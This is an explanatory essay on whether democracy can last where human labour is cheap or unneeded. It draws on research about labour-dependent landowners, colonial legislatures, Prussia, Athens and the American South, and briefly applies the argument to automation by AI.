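# Whether democracy is possible where human labour is cheap or has no value

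## What does it mean to say that democracy needs valuable labour?

The idea that democracy needs valuable labour belongs to political economy, the study of how wealth and political power affect each other, and it involves two claims. The historical claim is that societies which lived off slaves, serfs or very cheap workers rarely gave those workers a vote. The conditional claim is that if machines made human work worthless, democracy would fail, because the people who own and run things would no longer need anybody else's cooperation. AI researchers have recently applied this argument to government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), for example, compares a state run by AI to an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

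In 1966 the sociologist Barrington Moore argued that democracy cannot coexist with a strong class of landowners who practise labour-repressive agriculture, meaning farming in which law or force ties workers to the landowner. Later writers found too many exceptions and applied the claim to a broader group, the owners of labour-dependent agriculture. Their workers own no land and rely on them for a job or a plot, whether or not anyone uses force. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) reviews the motives for opposing democracy that this literature attributes to such landowners. A secret ballot and a free press weaken their control over how their workers vote. Under an elected government, they find it harder to get the laws and police that keep labour cheap. They also cannot move their land abroad if a new majority decides to tax it or divide it up. A landowner who employed nobody would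 share this last fear, so landowners who block democracy are not always defending a supply of labour.

Albertus also gives counterexamples. In Britain, powerful landowners ended up supporting democracy, and in Chile and Uruguay even labour-repressive landowners helped bring it about. The historical claim can therefore only be about a tendency.

The history of slavery does not establish that democracy would be impossible if labour had no value. Slaves had no vote in economies that could hardly have run without them, and an economy that needed no workers would be close to the opposite case. Whether the past is any guide depends on why labour is cheap, and there are at least three different reasons it can be.

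### What counts as a democracy

Democracy here means a system in which most adults may vote in fair, contested elections that decide who governs. The franchise is the right to vote, or the people who hold it. The elite are the minority who own most of the land or capital, or who control the state.

Researchers who compare democracy across many countries mostly use two ratings, Polity and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). Polity rates each country each year from −10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. *The Polity Project*, from the Center for Systemic Peace, suggests counting a country as a democracy from +6 upwards. The score covers 1800 to 2018 and has six components, which record how a country chooses its chief executive, what constrains that executive and how open political competition is. V-Dem runs from 0 to 1 and goes back to 1789. Our World in Data's *Democracy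 data* (2022) explains that V-Dem relies mostly on country experts, usually five or more per question for the years since 1900, and uses a statistical model to reconcile their answers.

Polity and V-Dem treat people without a vote very differently. Polity's coders leave out parts of the population that are "not yet effectively politicized", and the Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes Polity, notes that universal suffrage became a defining principle of democracy only in the contemporary period, which it dates from 1946. So apartheid South Africa scored in the democratic half of Polity's scale although its black majority could not vote. V-Dem counts the franchise directly. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists an additive and a multiplicative version of the same components, both of which feed into its index of electoral democracy.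 Where only a tenth of adults may vote, the multiplicative version cannot rise above 0.1, however clean the elections.

For most countries and years, the choice of rating makes little difference. In the data used in *Lord, Peasant... and Tractor?*, by the political scientists Samuels and Thomson, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. But they are likely to differ for societies that have slaves or allow only property owners to vote. Our World in Data gives the nineteenth-century United States as an example of a country for which the main ratings differ.

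The definition of democracy can also settle the question in advance. If most adults in a society are slaves without votes, it fails the test of democracy automatically, so its failure is not evidence that democracy needs valuable labour. A strict definition would also exclude nearly every state before the twentieth century, because women could not vote. The Lexical Index, one of the ratings Our World in Data lists, has a category called "exclusive democracy" for states that hold contested elections with an uncertain result but restrict who may take part. This category lets historians ask separately whether a society had real elections and whether its workers could vote in them.

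### Three reasons why labour can be cheap

Coerced labour is valuable work kept cheap by force, as in slavery and serfdom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) estimate in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that for most of human history the bulk of labour transactions depended on the threat of force. Abundant labour is uncoerced work that is cheap because there are many workers for the jobs available. Unneeded labour is work that earns almost nothing because something else does the job better and more cheaply.

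A small example shows how far apart these are. Suppose that a person needs 30 a year to stay alive.

On the first estate, land is plentiful and each worker produces 100. If the workers were free, rival landowners would bid for them until the wage came close to 100. The owner instead holds them as slaves, gives each one 30 and keeps 70, which is what control over one person is worth before the cost of guards.

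On the second estate the workers are free and the district is crowded. A hundred people work the land and together produce 6,000. The early arrivals added much more to the harvest than later ones. The hundredth adds only 30, and since any worker could replace any other, they all earn 30. The owner keeps the remaining 3,000, which comes from owning scarce land. Enslaving the workers would not raise that income, because a slave also costs 30 to keep and the owner would have to pay for guards as well.

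In the third case a machine can do the worker's job for 1, so nobody will pay a person much more than 1 to do it, however much the owner values the finished job. Keeping a slave would lose the owner money, since he would spend 30 on food to save 1 on the machine. The worker cannot live on the wage and needs other income, from property, relatives or the state.

| For a hundred workers | Coerced | Abundant | Unneeded |
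|---|---|---|---|
| One worker adds | 100 | 30 | about 1 |
| One worker receives | 30 | 30 | about 1 |
| Owner's gain from controlling one worker | 70, less the cost of force | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Owner's loss if one worker leaves | 70 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Owner's loss if all hundred leave | 7,000 | 3,000 | almost nothing |

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that a landowner gains from owning people only while their work yields clearly more than their keep. As population grows and the product of one more worker falls to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble. The landowner then has no reason to own people and profits from owning land instead. Domar added the condition that the workers become free "provided they stay poor".

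The slave and the free worker in this example differ in their outside option, the best alternative a worker has if he or she leaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky build their theory of coercion on it. In their model, a worker who refuses the job gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is what the worker could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker escapes. On the estate with plentiful land, *u* might be 100, the yield of a farm of one's own. A threat equivalent to a loss of 70 reduces the outside option to 30, and the slave stays for 30. The employer needs guards or political ties to make such threats, so they are worthwhile only where workers could get much more elsewhere than the employer wants to pay. In the crowded district, the next employer also pays 30, so poverty keeps workers at that wage without threats.

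The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital or land. On the crowded estate it is one half, or 3,000 out of 6,000. The labour share can fall even while wages rise. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Nobody pays a worker more than a computer would cost for the same job, so wages hit a ceiling. They stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, and on average they are higher than before. But total income grows with the stock of computing power, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. People could live comfortably in such an economy while contributing very little to it.

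Restrepo's equations also show why the labour share alone is a poor measure of how much an economy needs its workers. In an ordinary economy, labour and machines multiply each other's effect, so production stops if everyone stops work, even though wages may be half of income. In the economy Restrepo describes, the contributions of people and computers add up, so if everyone stopped work, output would fall only by the small part that labour contributes.

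### The leverage of the many and the elite's stake in control

Two forces come out of this example, and they pull in opposite directions when labour loses its value.

Leverage is what people can make rulers or employers concede by threatening to withhold something that those rulers or employers need. The bottom row of the table roughly measures it. In the crowded district, no single worker has any, because the owner can always hire someone else. All hundred together could cost the owner 3,000 by stopping work, if they can organise and the unemployed do not take their places. Workers whose jobs a machine does for 1 have no such threat to make, even together. The conditional claim rests on this difference. A union or a party can sometimes overcome the divisions that make abundant workers weak, but organising does not give unneeded workers anything to withhold, at least as workers.

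The elite's stake in control is what its members gain by keeping workers unfree. It is 70 per worker on the slave estate and nearly zero elsewhere. An owner who stands to lose 70 per worker has a strong reason to fight a government that might free the workers or let them choose the magistrates, but that reason disappears if the stake does. Samuels and Thomson make this argument about farm machinery. Once landowners need few workers, they no longer need political control over them, so their resistance to democracy should ease.

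A fall in the value of labour therefore takes away both the people's means of demanding democracy and one of the elite's main motives for refusing it. Domar encountered a version of this problem. When population grows, peasants become poorer, but their landlords become less inclined to interfere with their freedom. He could not determine the net effect on the peasants' position from his model without some account of politics.

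Cheap labour reduces both workers' leverage and the elite's motive for controlling them, but these effects do not necessarily cancel out. Domar's theory is about whether workers may leave, and a person can be free to leave and still have no vote. An owner who gains nothing from bondage may still fear an electorate that can tax land or machines, and that fear could grow if most voters had no wages and lived on public money. Losing a motive for refusing the vote also doesn't give the elite a motive for granting it. Weak pressure from below might be enough if the elite were indifferent, but if they were still somewhat afraid and the pressure had gone altogether, workers' loss of leverage would decide the outcome. The optimistic reading of cheap labour must therefore also assume that control over workers was the main thing the elite had been defending.

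### What would count as evidence

Most of the evidence on the historical claim comes from comparing countries. In Samuels and Thomson's data, countries with more labour-dependent agriculture have lower Polity scores, with a correlation of −0.52, and countries with more tractors have higher ones, at 0.55. Both correlations are consistent with the idea that landowners who need many workers are bad for democracy, but they don't establish it, because rich countries tend to have tractors, few landless farm workers and elections. A better test would compare countries at similar levels of income and check whether the change in farming came before the change in government.

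Slave societies are weaker evidence for the conditional claim than they look. They show how owners behave when each worker is worth 70 to whoever controls that worker. If such owners nearly always fought against a wide franchise, that supports the idea that they had a stake in control. But it doesn't show how they would have behaved without that stake, and slave societies are the wrong place to look for people whom nobody needed.

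The ideal test would be a country whose citizens already had the vote, and which stayed rich while their work lost its value. The conditional claim would be refuted if fair elections lasted there for generations with the labour share close to zero, and supported if elections became a formality as the state and the owners stopped needing anyone. No country has been through full automation, in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, so the evidence has to come from partial cases. Mechanised farming is a good one because the two forces should have opposite effects there. When machines replace farm workers, democracy should weaken if leverage matters more, and become likelier if the elite's stake matters more. Oil states are evidence about the leverage of taxpayers more than that of workers, since their governments can fund themselves with little taxation.

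The arrival and survival of democracy also need separate tests. Albertus measured, for the years since 1930, what percentage of each country's population worked in agriculture and relied on employers or landlords for access to land. A high percentage had no clear link with whether a country became democratic. It was associated with democratic breakdown until about the 1970s, when in many countries the link with democracy began to turn positive. Albertus's best explanation is that landowners who had seen land reform in a neighbouring country, or who faced a rural insurgency, came to fear dictatorship more than democracy, because land reform is more common under dictators than under elected governments. The conditional claim is mainly about survival, since the citizens it concerns already have the vote. Even if their ancestors won the vote because their labour was needed, citizens today might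 be able to keep it when theirs is not.

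## Did societies built on slave and serf labour sustain democracy?

Slaves and serfs almost never had a vote, but before about 1800 hardly anyone else did either. Nearly every state was a monarchy, an empire or an oligarchy, whatever kind of labour it used. Suppose that one state in a hundred held real elections, and that bondage had no effect on which states did. A historian who examined fifty slave or serf societies would still have a 60 per cent chance of finding no democracy among them. These societies were also mostly rural and illiterate, and either condition might have prevented democracy even without slavery. A fair test has to compare places that share a ruler or a period but differ in who works the land.

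Paine (2018), in *Colonial Institutions and Democracy*, recorded when each of 119 Western European colonies first had an elected legislature. Around 1800, such legislatures were common across Britain's settler colonies, whether the land suited family farms, as in Canada, or sugar plantations worked by slaves, as in the Caribbean. Spain allowed no colony-wide legislature in any of its American colonies, whatever they grew. In Paine's statistical model, which covers 1600 to 1945, a British colony where Europeans had ever made up at least 5 per cent of the population had a 71 per cent chance of having an elected legislature, compared with 11 per cent for a similar colony of another empire. Paine (2019), in *Democratic Contradictions in European Settler Colonies*, found the same contrast among 144 colonies.

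Slave owners, then, could still hold elections among themselves, and they did so where they came from a country with a parliament to copy. What they did when their workers might have gained the vote is better evidence of their attitude to full democracy.

### Landlords who need cheap workers

According to Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009), Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* set out to explain why Britain, France and the United States became free while Germany, Russia and Japan, which modernised just as energetically, ended up as dictatorships. Part of Moore's answer was that landowners who hold workers through serfdom, debt or vagrancy laws need courts and police to bring back those who leave. They therefore ally themselves with whoever controls the state, and prefer rulers who do not answer to the workers. In Moore's view, whether these landowners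 could block democracy depended on how strong they were compared with other classes, above all the bourgeoisie, the owners of trade and industry.

Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens revised this argument in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), which compared today's rich democracies with Latin America and the Caribbean. They concluded that labour-dependent landlords, not only labour-repressive ones, were the most consistent opponents of democracy. Huber and Stephens restated the case in *Capitalism and Democracy, Revisited* (2022), edited by McElroy. Such landlords resisted democracy and worked to undermine elected governments in Germany, Italy and Spain. In Switzerland, Norway and the north and west of the United States, small and medium farmers owned most of the land, and democracy arrived with little help from an industrial working class.

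The revision matters because legal bondage was uncommon among the landlords whom Huber and Stephens studied. In a 1995 passage that Albertus quotes, they wrote that landlords kept labour cheap mainly by closing off rural people's alternatives, denying them access to land and water and preventing them from organising.

On the crowded estate in the earlier example, a hundred free workers earned 30 each, the owner kept 3,000, and control over the workers seemed to be worth nothing. But suppose an elected government opened up public land on which a worker could make 50. The owner would have to pay 50 to keep anyone, which would cost him up to 2,000 of his 3,000. So although he would gain nothing by owning any one worker, he has a strong interest in keeping them all landless. Cheap free labour can therefore give an elite almost as strong a motive to resist democracy as slavery does, provided the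 elite still needs the work.

### What such landlords had to fear

Most obviously, low wages were at stake. In many districts one large landowner was the only employer. A law that protected farm unions or set a minimum wage would have broken his hold over workers. So would repealing vagrancy laws and abolishing debt bondage, because workers who could leave for the towns could bargain.

Schools threatened landlords more slowly. They required taxes, and they taught farm workers' children skills that they could sell elsewhere. Huber and Stephens also list literacy and the growth of towns among the changes that helped the middle classes to organise. According to Paine, officials in London had more reason than planters in the British Caribbean to educate the black population there.

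The secret ballot mattered because landlords could control their workers' votes. If a worker lives in the landlord's cottage and votes in the open, the landlord can punish the wrong vote with eviction. But eviction also hurts the landlord unless a replacement is easy to find. The political scientist Isabela Mares found that Prussian landowners who were short of workers had more to lose by intimidating them, and were more willing to support electoral secrecy. Albertus counts this among the findings that do not fit Moore, although it fits the logic of labour dependence quite well, since landowners defended open voting where it gave them easy control over their workers.

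Landowners also feared land reform, and would have feared it even if they employed nobody, so their resistance to extending the vote does not by itself show that they were protecting their labour supply.

### Prussia, the sugar islands and Brazil

Prussia, the largest state in Germany, abolished serfdom in 1807. From 1849 to 1918, all adult men could vote for its lower house, but the law sorted them into three classes by the tax they paid and gave each class equal weight, so the votes of a few rich men counted for as much as those of thousands of poor men. This system survived at least seventeen attempts at reform. In elections to the national parliament, the same men had equal votes and a secret ballot.

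In May 1912 Prussia's lower house voted down a bill to democratise the franchise. *Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization?* (Ziblatt, 2008) matched the deputies' votes with the distribution of farmland in their districts, as recorded in an 1895 census. Every district had the same king, laws and election rules, which rules out some other explanations for differences in the votes. With all other variables at their averages, a deputy from the district with the most equal landholding had an estimated 96 per cent chance of supporting reform, compared with 10 per cent for a deputy from the district with the least equal landholding. Unequal landholding reduced support for reform even among districts with similar income inequality.

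Those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The effect of inequality on votes is statistically clear only when the model includes the square and the cube of inequality, which lets the fitted line bend twice. With a straight line or a single bend, the effect is still negative but too weak to distinguish from chance. Deputies also considered how their own parties would do under the new rules, and 47 of them decided the outcome by abstaining against their party's line. The vote is good evidence that large landowners opposed the new rules, but it cannot separate their fear for their labour from their fear for their land, because the census figures show who held the land and not how many workers each estate needed.

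The British Caribbean comes nearer to a direct test of slavery. Around 1830 slaves outnumbered whites by about six to one in Barbados and by more than thirty to one in Grenada. Britain outlawed slavery throughout its empire in 1833, and an equal vote for the freed people would have ended planter rule at the first election. Paine describes how the planters tightened the property qualification for voting but exempted whites who had qualified under the old rules. In the 1860s Jamaica had 1,457 voters in a population of about 441,000. In each of the five colonies with figures, no more than about 1.5 per cent of people could vote, although some of the population counts are decades older than the voter counts. According to McElroy's summary of work by the sociologist Ricarda Hammer, administrators justified the exclusion by treating freed people's reluctance to keep working on the plantations as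 a sign that they were not ready for political rights.

Even this tiny electorate came to look risky. In 1865 former slaves led a revolt at Morant Bay in Jamaica, and the government crushed it. The governor then told the assembly that only a strong government could save the island from more violence, and the assembly voted to abolish itself in favour of direct rule by the Crown. Most of the other colonies did the same over the next decade or so. By 1880 only the Bahamas, Barbados, Bermuda and Dominica still had elected legislatures.

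Fear of black voters was probably the main reason the islands' assemblies dissolved themselves, but not the only one. Sugar had become less profitable since abolition, and a growing number of planters thought a powerful executive would attract investment. *Elite Identity and Political Accountability* (Carvalho and Dippel, 2016) examines the race, occupation and votes of legislators on ten of the islands. Emancipation had brought in new members who were more accountable to the population, and every assembly whose membership changed substantially eventually dissolved itself. This would be expected if planters gave up assemblies they were starting to lose.

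These islands were still able to become democratic after slavery. Following strikes and riots in the 1930s, Britain conceded universal suffrage, starting with Jamaica in 1944. Paine lists eleven former British colonies in the region, nine of which were democracies throughout their first ten years of independence. By then the planters had long ago handed political control to London, and foreign companies had bought much of their land. The islands' history is therefore evidence that rule by planters hinders democracy, but much weaker evidence that a country founded on slavery cannot become democratic later.

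Europeans in Africa behaved similarly without formal slavery. They drove Africans off much of the best land, which gave white employers cheap workers who had nowhere else to go. In South Africa, whites were about 20 per cent of the population and held 87 per cent of the land. Paine studied 43 African countries between 1955 and 1970 and found that in those with few European settlers, 70 per cent of the population had the legal right to vote, compared with 26 per cent in those that had had many. But only six countries were in the second group, and all six went through a major war before Africans gained majority rule.

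Settlers also had a reason to fear the vote that was unrelated to labour. They were a small minority and could expect to lose any fair election. *Colonial origins of democracy and dictatorship* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) contrasts them with the whites of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, where a wide franchise usually left the white elite in power because most voters were white too.

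In Brazil the landowners and the workers were citizens of the same independent country. Slavery ended there in 1888, and the republic founded a year later let only literate men vote. That excluded most of the people who had worked on the plantations, and illiterate Brazilians did not get the vote back until 1985. Large electorates became common in Latin America's former Spanish and Portuguese colonies only in the 1950s, more than a century after most of them gained independence. Paine reports that landowners consistently worked against a wider franchise.

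Landowners were only partly to blame for this. Huber and Stephens point out that industry developed late in Latin America, which left the working class small, and that the United States helped undermine or overthrow elected governments, including those of Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. But Brazil's landowners stayed powerful for a long time. Around 1980, farms of less than five hectares made up 37 per cent of holdings but had only 1.3 per cent of the land. When the country returned to democracy in that decade, the landowners' group in Congress, the *bancada ruralista*, no longer needed to keep the poor from voting. It lobbied successfully for stronger property rights and for limits on what reforming local politicians could do.

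### Landowners and democracy since 1930

Albertus made the broadest test of whether such cases are typical. The measure of labour dependence is the number of farming families minus the number of farms whose operators own them or hold them as securely as owners, divided by the number of all families. A country with 1,000 families, of whom 600 farm and 350 have a farm of their own, scores 25 per cent. Actual scores range from 0.1 per cent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73.2 per cent in Iraq in the early 1950s, with an average of 21.6 per cent.

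The measure counts tenants and sharecroppers as dependent because landlords in most countries could easily evict them. In what is now South Korea, about half of all farmers rented all their land just before the Second World War. Rent was 50 to 60 per cent of the crop, and leases were spoken. The measure works less well where tenants had long leases, as in Britain, or where chiefs allocate land by custom, as in much of Africa. It also starts in 1930, so it mainly covers free but landless workers and provides little evidence about slavery or serfdom.

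The main model estimates, for each country in each year, how likely a dictatorship was to become a democracy and how likely a democracy was to stay one. It allows for income, economic growth, oil, the size of the towns, ethnic diversity and earlier changes of regime. To count as a democracy, a country needed an elected government and legislature, more than one party, and at least one peaceful handover after the incumbent lost power. A country could meet that standard with a restricted franchise, so Albertus tested the franchise separately.

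Over the whole period, democracies were less likely to survive where labour dependence was higher. Before adjustment for other factors, an increase of two standard deviations, which is a large difference between countries, raised the likelihood of breakdown by an estimated 24 per cent. The link persisted when Albertus adjusted for those factors, including income inequality. Albertus also modelled changes within each country over time. When labour dependence was ten percentage points higher, a country's Polity score was about 5 points lower on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 100, about 2 per cent fewer adults had the vote, and elections were less free and fair.

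Splitting the data at 1974 changes the result. Portugal's dictatorship fell that year, and a wave of new democracies followed in southern Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Before 1974, democracies with many dependent farm workers were clearly more likely than others to collapse, but afterwards there was no detectable difference. Dictatorships with many dependent workers became somewhat more likely than others to turn democratic after 1974, though chance alone could produce an effect that large almost one time in ten. Splitting the data at any other year between 1968 and 1980 gave similar results.

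Albertus tested three explanations for the change. The first was that landowners had less to fear from voters at home once they could sell land to foreigners and move the money abroad. The data did not support this. Landowners in countries open to foreign capital were no more supportive of democracy than those in closed economies, and most countries opened up only in the 1990s, too late to explain the change.

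The evidence gives more support to fear of land reform, which dictators had carried out in Cuba, Peru and elsewhere. Labour dependence did less damage to a democracy's survival when more of the countries around it had redistributed land in the previous ten years. In the model, the damage is about 4.0 in a region with no land reform and falls by 0.7 for each additional tenth of the region that carried it out, reaching zero at nearly 60 per cent. The average was 15 per cent, so this explanation can account for the regions with the most land reform but hardly for the whole world. Land reform in neighbouring countries also did not measurably strengthen the link between labour dependence and new democracies.

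Albertus found that dictatorships with many dependent workers were more likely to become democratic during civil conflict, which he defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. During such conflict, labour dependence also no longer endangered existing democracies. Landowners in El Salvador and South Africa found that fighting an insurgency cost more than a settlement would. In this explanation, workers and their allies did much to bring about democracy by making repression expensive. Samuels and Thomson offer a rival explanation, in which tractors reduced the number of workers that landowners had to control.

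Landowners who accepted elections limited the harm that elections could do them. Democracies with high labour dependence were more likely to keep a constitution written under a dictatorship, less likely to let towns and villages elect their own governments, and gave property stronger legal protection. In Colombia, landowners supported the return to democracy in 1958 under a constitution from the previous century. Rural districts had more seats than their population justified, which gave landowners an effective veto over land reform even though poor Colombians could vote.

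### The exceptions

Mahoney's chapter *Knowledge Accumulation in Comparative Historical Research* (2014, first published in 2003) reviewed the studies that Moore's original claim had inspired and found that "new evidence is sufficient to falsify" it. Mahoney thought the version about labour-dependent landlords had much better support, and saw solid evidence that powerful landlords of this kind make democracy less likely both to begin and to last. Albertus's later figures support the view that such landlords made democracy less likely to last, at least before the 1970s, but not that they kept it from beginning.

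Most of the cases that refuted Moore's version are Latin American. Besides Chile and Uruguay, they include Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay, where labour-repressive landowners stayed out of the coalitions that supported dictators. But researchers have found that labour-repressive landowners blocked democracy in Austria, Brazil, El Salvador, Guatemala and South Africa. Such landowners have often obstructed democracy, but less consistently than Moore claimed.

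Britain is a weaker exception than it appears, because English serfdom had died out centuries before the landowners came to support democracy. By then they hired workers or let their land to tenants. Their support is evidence against the view that all great landowners oppose democracy, but Moore did not hold that view. The landowners who supported democracy more recently in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela are stronger exceptions, because some of them did depend on cheap labour. Colombia's case suggests that these landowners wanted their property protected and would support any kind of government that offered this.

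The political scientist Deborah Yashar argued that even a weak landowning class can keep democracy out if the poorer classes fail to form a coalition against it. Conversely, democracy survived in the United States as a whole even though farming in the South remained labour-repressive long after the Civil War. For much of that time, however, the people who did the farm work could not vote in the states where they lived.

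## How did Athens and the American South combine elections with slavery?

Athens is stronger evidence than the sugar islands that slavery and democracy can coexist. From about 508 to 322 BC, with two short interruptions, a man who rowed for wages there had the same vote as a man who owned a workshop full of slaves. In the American South by the 1850s, nearly all white men could vote, while about a third of the people were slaves.

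### How Athenian citizens ruled

Any adult male citizen could speak and vote in the assembly, which by the later fourth century BC held forty regular meetings a year. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*, which a pupil may have written, describes a council of five hundred that prepared the assembly's business. A lottery chose its members, and nobody could serve more than twice. Lotteries also filled the juries and most other posts. Athenians elected their generals and a few treasurers, so elections chose only a small share of those who governed. The city paid jurors and councillors, and eventually those who attended the assembly, so that poor men could afford to miss a day's work.

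Population figures for Athens are rough. The city had perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 adult male citizens in 431 BC, when its long war with Sparta began, and about 30,000 a century later. An ancient report of a census in the late fourth century gives 10,000 metics (resident foreigners and freed slaves, who had no vote) and 400,000 slaves. Hardly any historian now believes the slave figure. Akrigg (2019), in *Population Size 2*, lists modern estimates of the number of slaves from 20,000 to 115,000, and the median in another survey of a dozen estimates is 78,000.

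Athens had 30,000 citizen men, as many citizen women, 10,000 metics and 80,000 slaves. Only the citizen men could take part in politics, about one person in five, leaving aside citizens' children. Athens therefore fails the modern test that most adults can vote, and is one of the "exclusive democracies". But the voters included thousands of poor labourers, and historians have long argued over whether slavery made their participation possible.

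### Did slavery make the democracy possible?

Before Athens had a democracy, poor Athenians could become slaves. According to Aristotle, a few men held all the land, and tenants who fell behind on rent risked slavery for themselves and their children. In 594 BC the reformer Solon cancelled debts and banned loans that used the borrower's person as collateral. *The Athenian Constitution* ranks this ban first among the most democratic of Solon's measures.

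The historian M. I. Finley argued that the ban also created a demand for foreign slaves. Rich landowners could no longer force their neighbours to work for them, so they bought people from abroad, and freedom and slavery grew together in Greece. If this is right, imported slaves gave the elite much less reason to control poor citizens. A calculation by the historian Robin Osborne, which Akrigg describes, fits this idea. In the fourth century the estates of the richest 2,000 or 3,000 citizens probably needed about 15,000 people at harvest, while the other 25,000 or so households could mostly manage with their own families. The timing fits less well, because almost ninety years and a long tyranny came between Solon's ban and the start of the democracy.

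The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued in *Freedom in the Making of Western Culture* (1991) that people came to prize freedom because they lived among slaves and could see what its absence meant.

A. H. M. Jones took nearly the opposite view in *Athenian Democracy* (1957). He thought that Athens had only 20,000 to 30,000 slaves and that most citizens owned none. One of his arguments uses a speech in which Demosthenes complains that tax collectors seized a servant girl "if anyone employed one". About 6,000 of 21,000 citizens paid the tax. If even some of these taxpayers had no maid, fewer than a quarter of all citizens can have had one.

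Akrigg rejects Jones's low total by counting the slaves Athens needed for its wars. A fleet of 200 ships would have carried about 13,000 slaves if they made up a third of each crew. The heavy infantry took at least another 5,000 or 6,000 on campaign as attendants, bringing the total to nearly 20,000. Around 12,000 more worked for the city or in the silver mines. These men alone roughly equal Jones's total, and the count does not yet include women.

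Although Athens had many slaves, hardly anyone now believes that slaves and public pay freed ordinary citizens from manual work. Michael Jameson argued that as the population grew, farmers had to put more labour into the same fields, and that owning a slave let them do this and still have time for public life. Ellen Meiksins Wood replied that most farmers relied on neighbours and hired hands. Akrigg finds Jameson more convincing, but thinks that many farmers needed the extra labour just to survive.

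Slavery was not enough to produce a democracy. Sparta lived off a whole subject people, the helots, and remained an oligarchy. In *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* (1989), Josiah Ober attributes the stability of Athens largely to the power of ordinary citizens as an audience. Rich politicians and litigants had to speak and behave in ways that would win over mass assemblies and juries. Slavery probably made it easier for the rich to accept equal votes for poorer citizens. Historians cannot easily test whether the democracy could have survived without slavery, because the Greek cities they might compare with Athens had slaves too.

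### What poor citizens supplied

Athenian power depended on triremes, warships with crews of about 200, mostly rowers. Heavy infantrymen bought their own armour, but a man needed no property to row. An unknown opponent of democracy admitted in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fifth-century BC pamphlet, that the poor were right to have more than the rich, since "it is the people who man the ships and impart strength to the city". Even if a third of the crews were slaves, 200 ships needed some 27,000 free men. Many of these were foreigners, but the classicist David Rosenbloom argues from a surviving naval list that Athenians were conspicuously dominant in the crews.

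In 411 BC the rowers had a chance to use this leverage. While most of the fleet was at the island of Samos, oligarchs in Athens abolished pay for public office and planned to restrict political rights to five thousand men with property. Thucydides reports that the sailors at Samos dismissed the officers they distrusted and swore to uphold the democracy. The oligarchs, who had few ships of their own, lost a sea battle and fell from power after about four months. Athens restored full democracy the following year.

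A second oligarchy took over in 404 BC, after Sparta had starved Athens into surrender and taken nearly all its ships. This fits the idea that poor citizens' right to vote depended on their rowing in the fleet. But exiled democrats fought their way back within a year without a navy, so rowing cannot have been the only source of poor citizens' power.

Slaves also rowed in the Athenian fleet and usually gained nothing by it. In 406 BC, when Athens was desperate to rescue a blockaded squadron, it promised freedom to slaves who joined the relief fleet. Some scholars infer from this that slaves did not normally row. Akrigg follows the historian Peter Hunt in thinking that they did, and that the promise was meant to keep them loyal in a crisis. If so, Athens had always needed their rowing, and it offered them freedom because they might desert.

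### Equality among white men in Virginia

In *Slavery and Freedom* (1972), the historian Edmund Morgan argued that slavery helped to produce political equality among white Virginians. The colony's tobacco planters at first relied on English servants, who worked for a fixed number of years and then went free. Most newcomers initially died young, so few lived long enough to want land. When they began to live longer, the colony filled with freedmen who could not afford land because large planters had taken so much of it. By 1676 about a quarter of Virginia's free men were landless.

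The freedmen were mostly young and single, and they had guns because the colony feared attacks by Indians and Dutch ships. In 1676 many of them joined Bacon's Rebellion, the largest popular rising in the colonies before the American Revolution. The governor, William Berkeley, estimated that at least six-sevenths of the people were "Poore Endebted Discontented and Armed". The assembly lengthened servants' terms and had already restricted the right to vote, but neither measure disarmed the freedmen.

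Planters meanwhile began to buy Africans in large numbers. As deaths fell, a slave for life became a better bargain than a servant for a few years, and Morgan does not think that planters were trying to make peace with poor whites. By 1700 slaves made up about half of Virginia's labour force. Fewer servants arrived, so fewer landless men finished their service each year, and those already in the colony found it easier to get a farm and perhaps a slave. Between 1680 and 1720 the elected House of Burgesses replaced the council of great landowners as the main organ of government, and its members grew closer to the small farmers who elected them.

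Morgan also draws on the political ideas of the time. Thomas Jefferson believed that a man who depended on someone else for his living could never be truly free, so he distrusted landless craftsmen. Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish champion of liberty whom Jefferson admired, proposed enslaving 200,000 idle poor. In eighteenth-century Virginia most of the dependent poor were already slaves, so the colony's leaders could praise the equality of free men without worrying that landless labourers would claim it.

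*The American Dilemma* (2013), a historian's look back at Morgan's work, concludes that Morgan was broadly right. Allen was much more critical in *Slavery, Racism, and Democracy*, and accused Morgan of offering historians of American liberty a defence against historians of oppression. Morgan's account also does not make slavery necessary for democracy. New Englanders had town democracy with few slaves, and Morgan himself wrote that poor Virginians might have had both land and liberty if the frontier had been safer or the great planters had given up some of their holdings.

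A similar argument applies to the country as a whole. Facing South's *The Right to Vote in the South* (2002) points out that American states extended the vote to more people before they had many factory workers, and when the country's equivalent of a peasantry was not going to get the vote anyway. Property owners could therefore let poorer white men vote without giving power to the people who worked their fields.

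### Louisiana gives Black men the vote and takes it back

Louisiana abolished its taxpaying requirement in 1845 and let free white men vote even if they were poor or illiterate, although it still excluded paupers and serving soldiers. It also excluded thousands of free men of colour, some of whom were well educated and owned slaves. Judge John Minor Wisdom traced the state's later voting history in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963).

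After the Civil War, Congress required the defeated states to let Black men vote. In 1867 Louisiana had 84,527 Black registered voters and 45,189 white ones, and over the next three decades Black Louisianans served as congressmen, state senators and, briefly, governor. Across the South, according to the economic historian Gavin Wright, Black voters and officials worked to raise taxes, support public schools and widen access to land. Landlords who depended on labour feared much the same policies elsewhere. White Southerners attacked these policies first with violence and later by changing the law.

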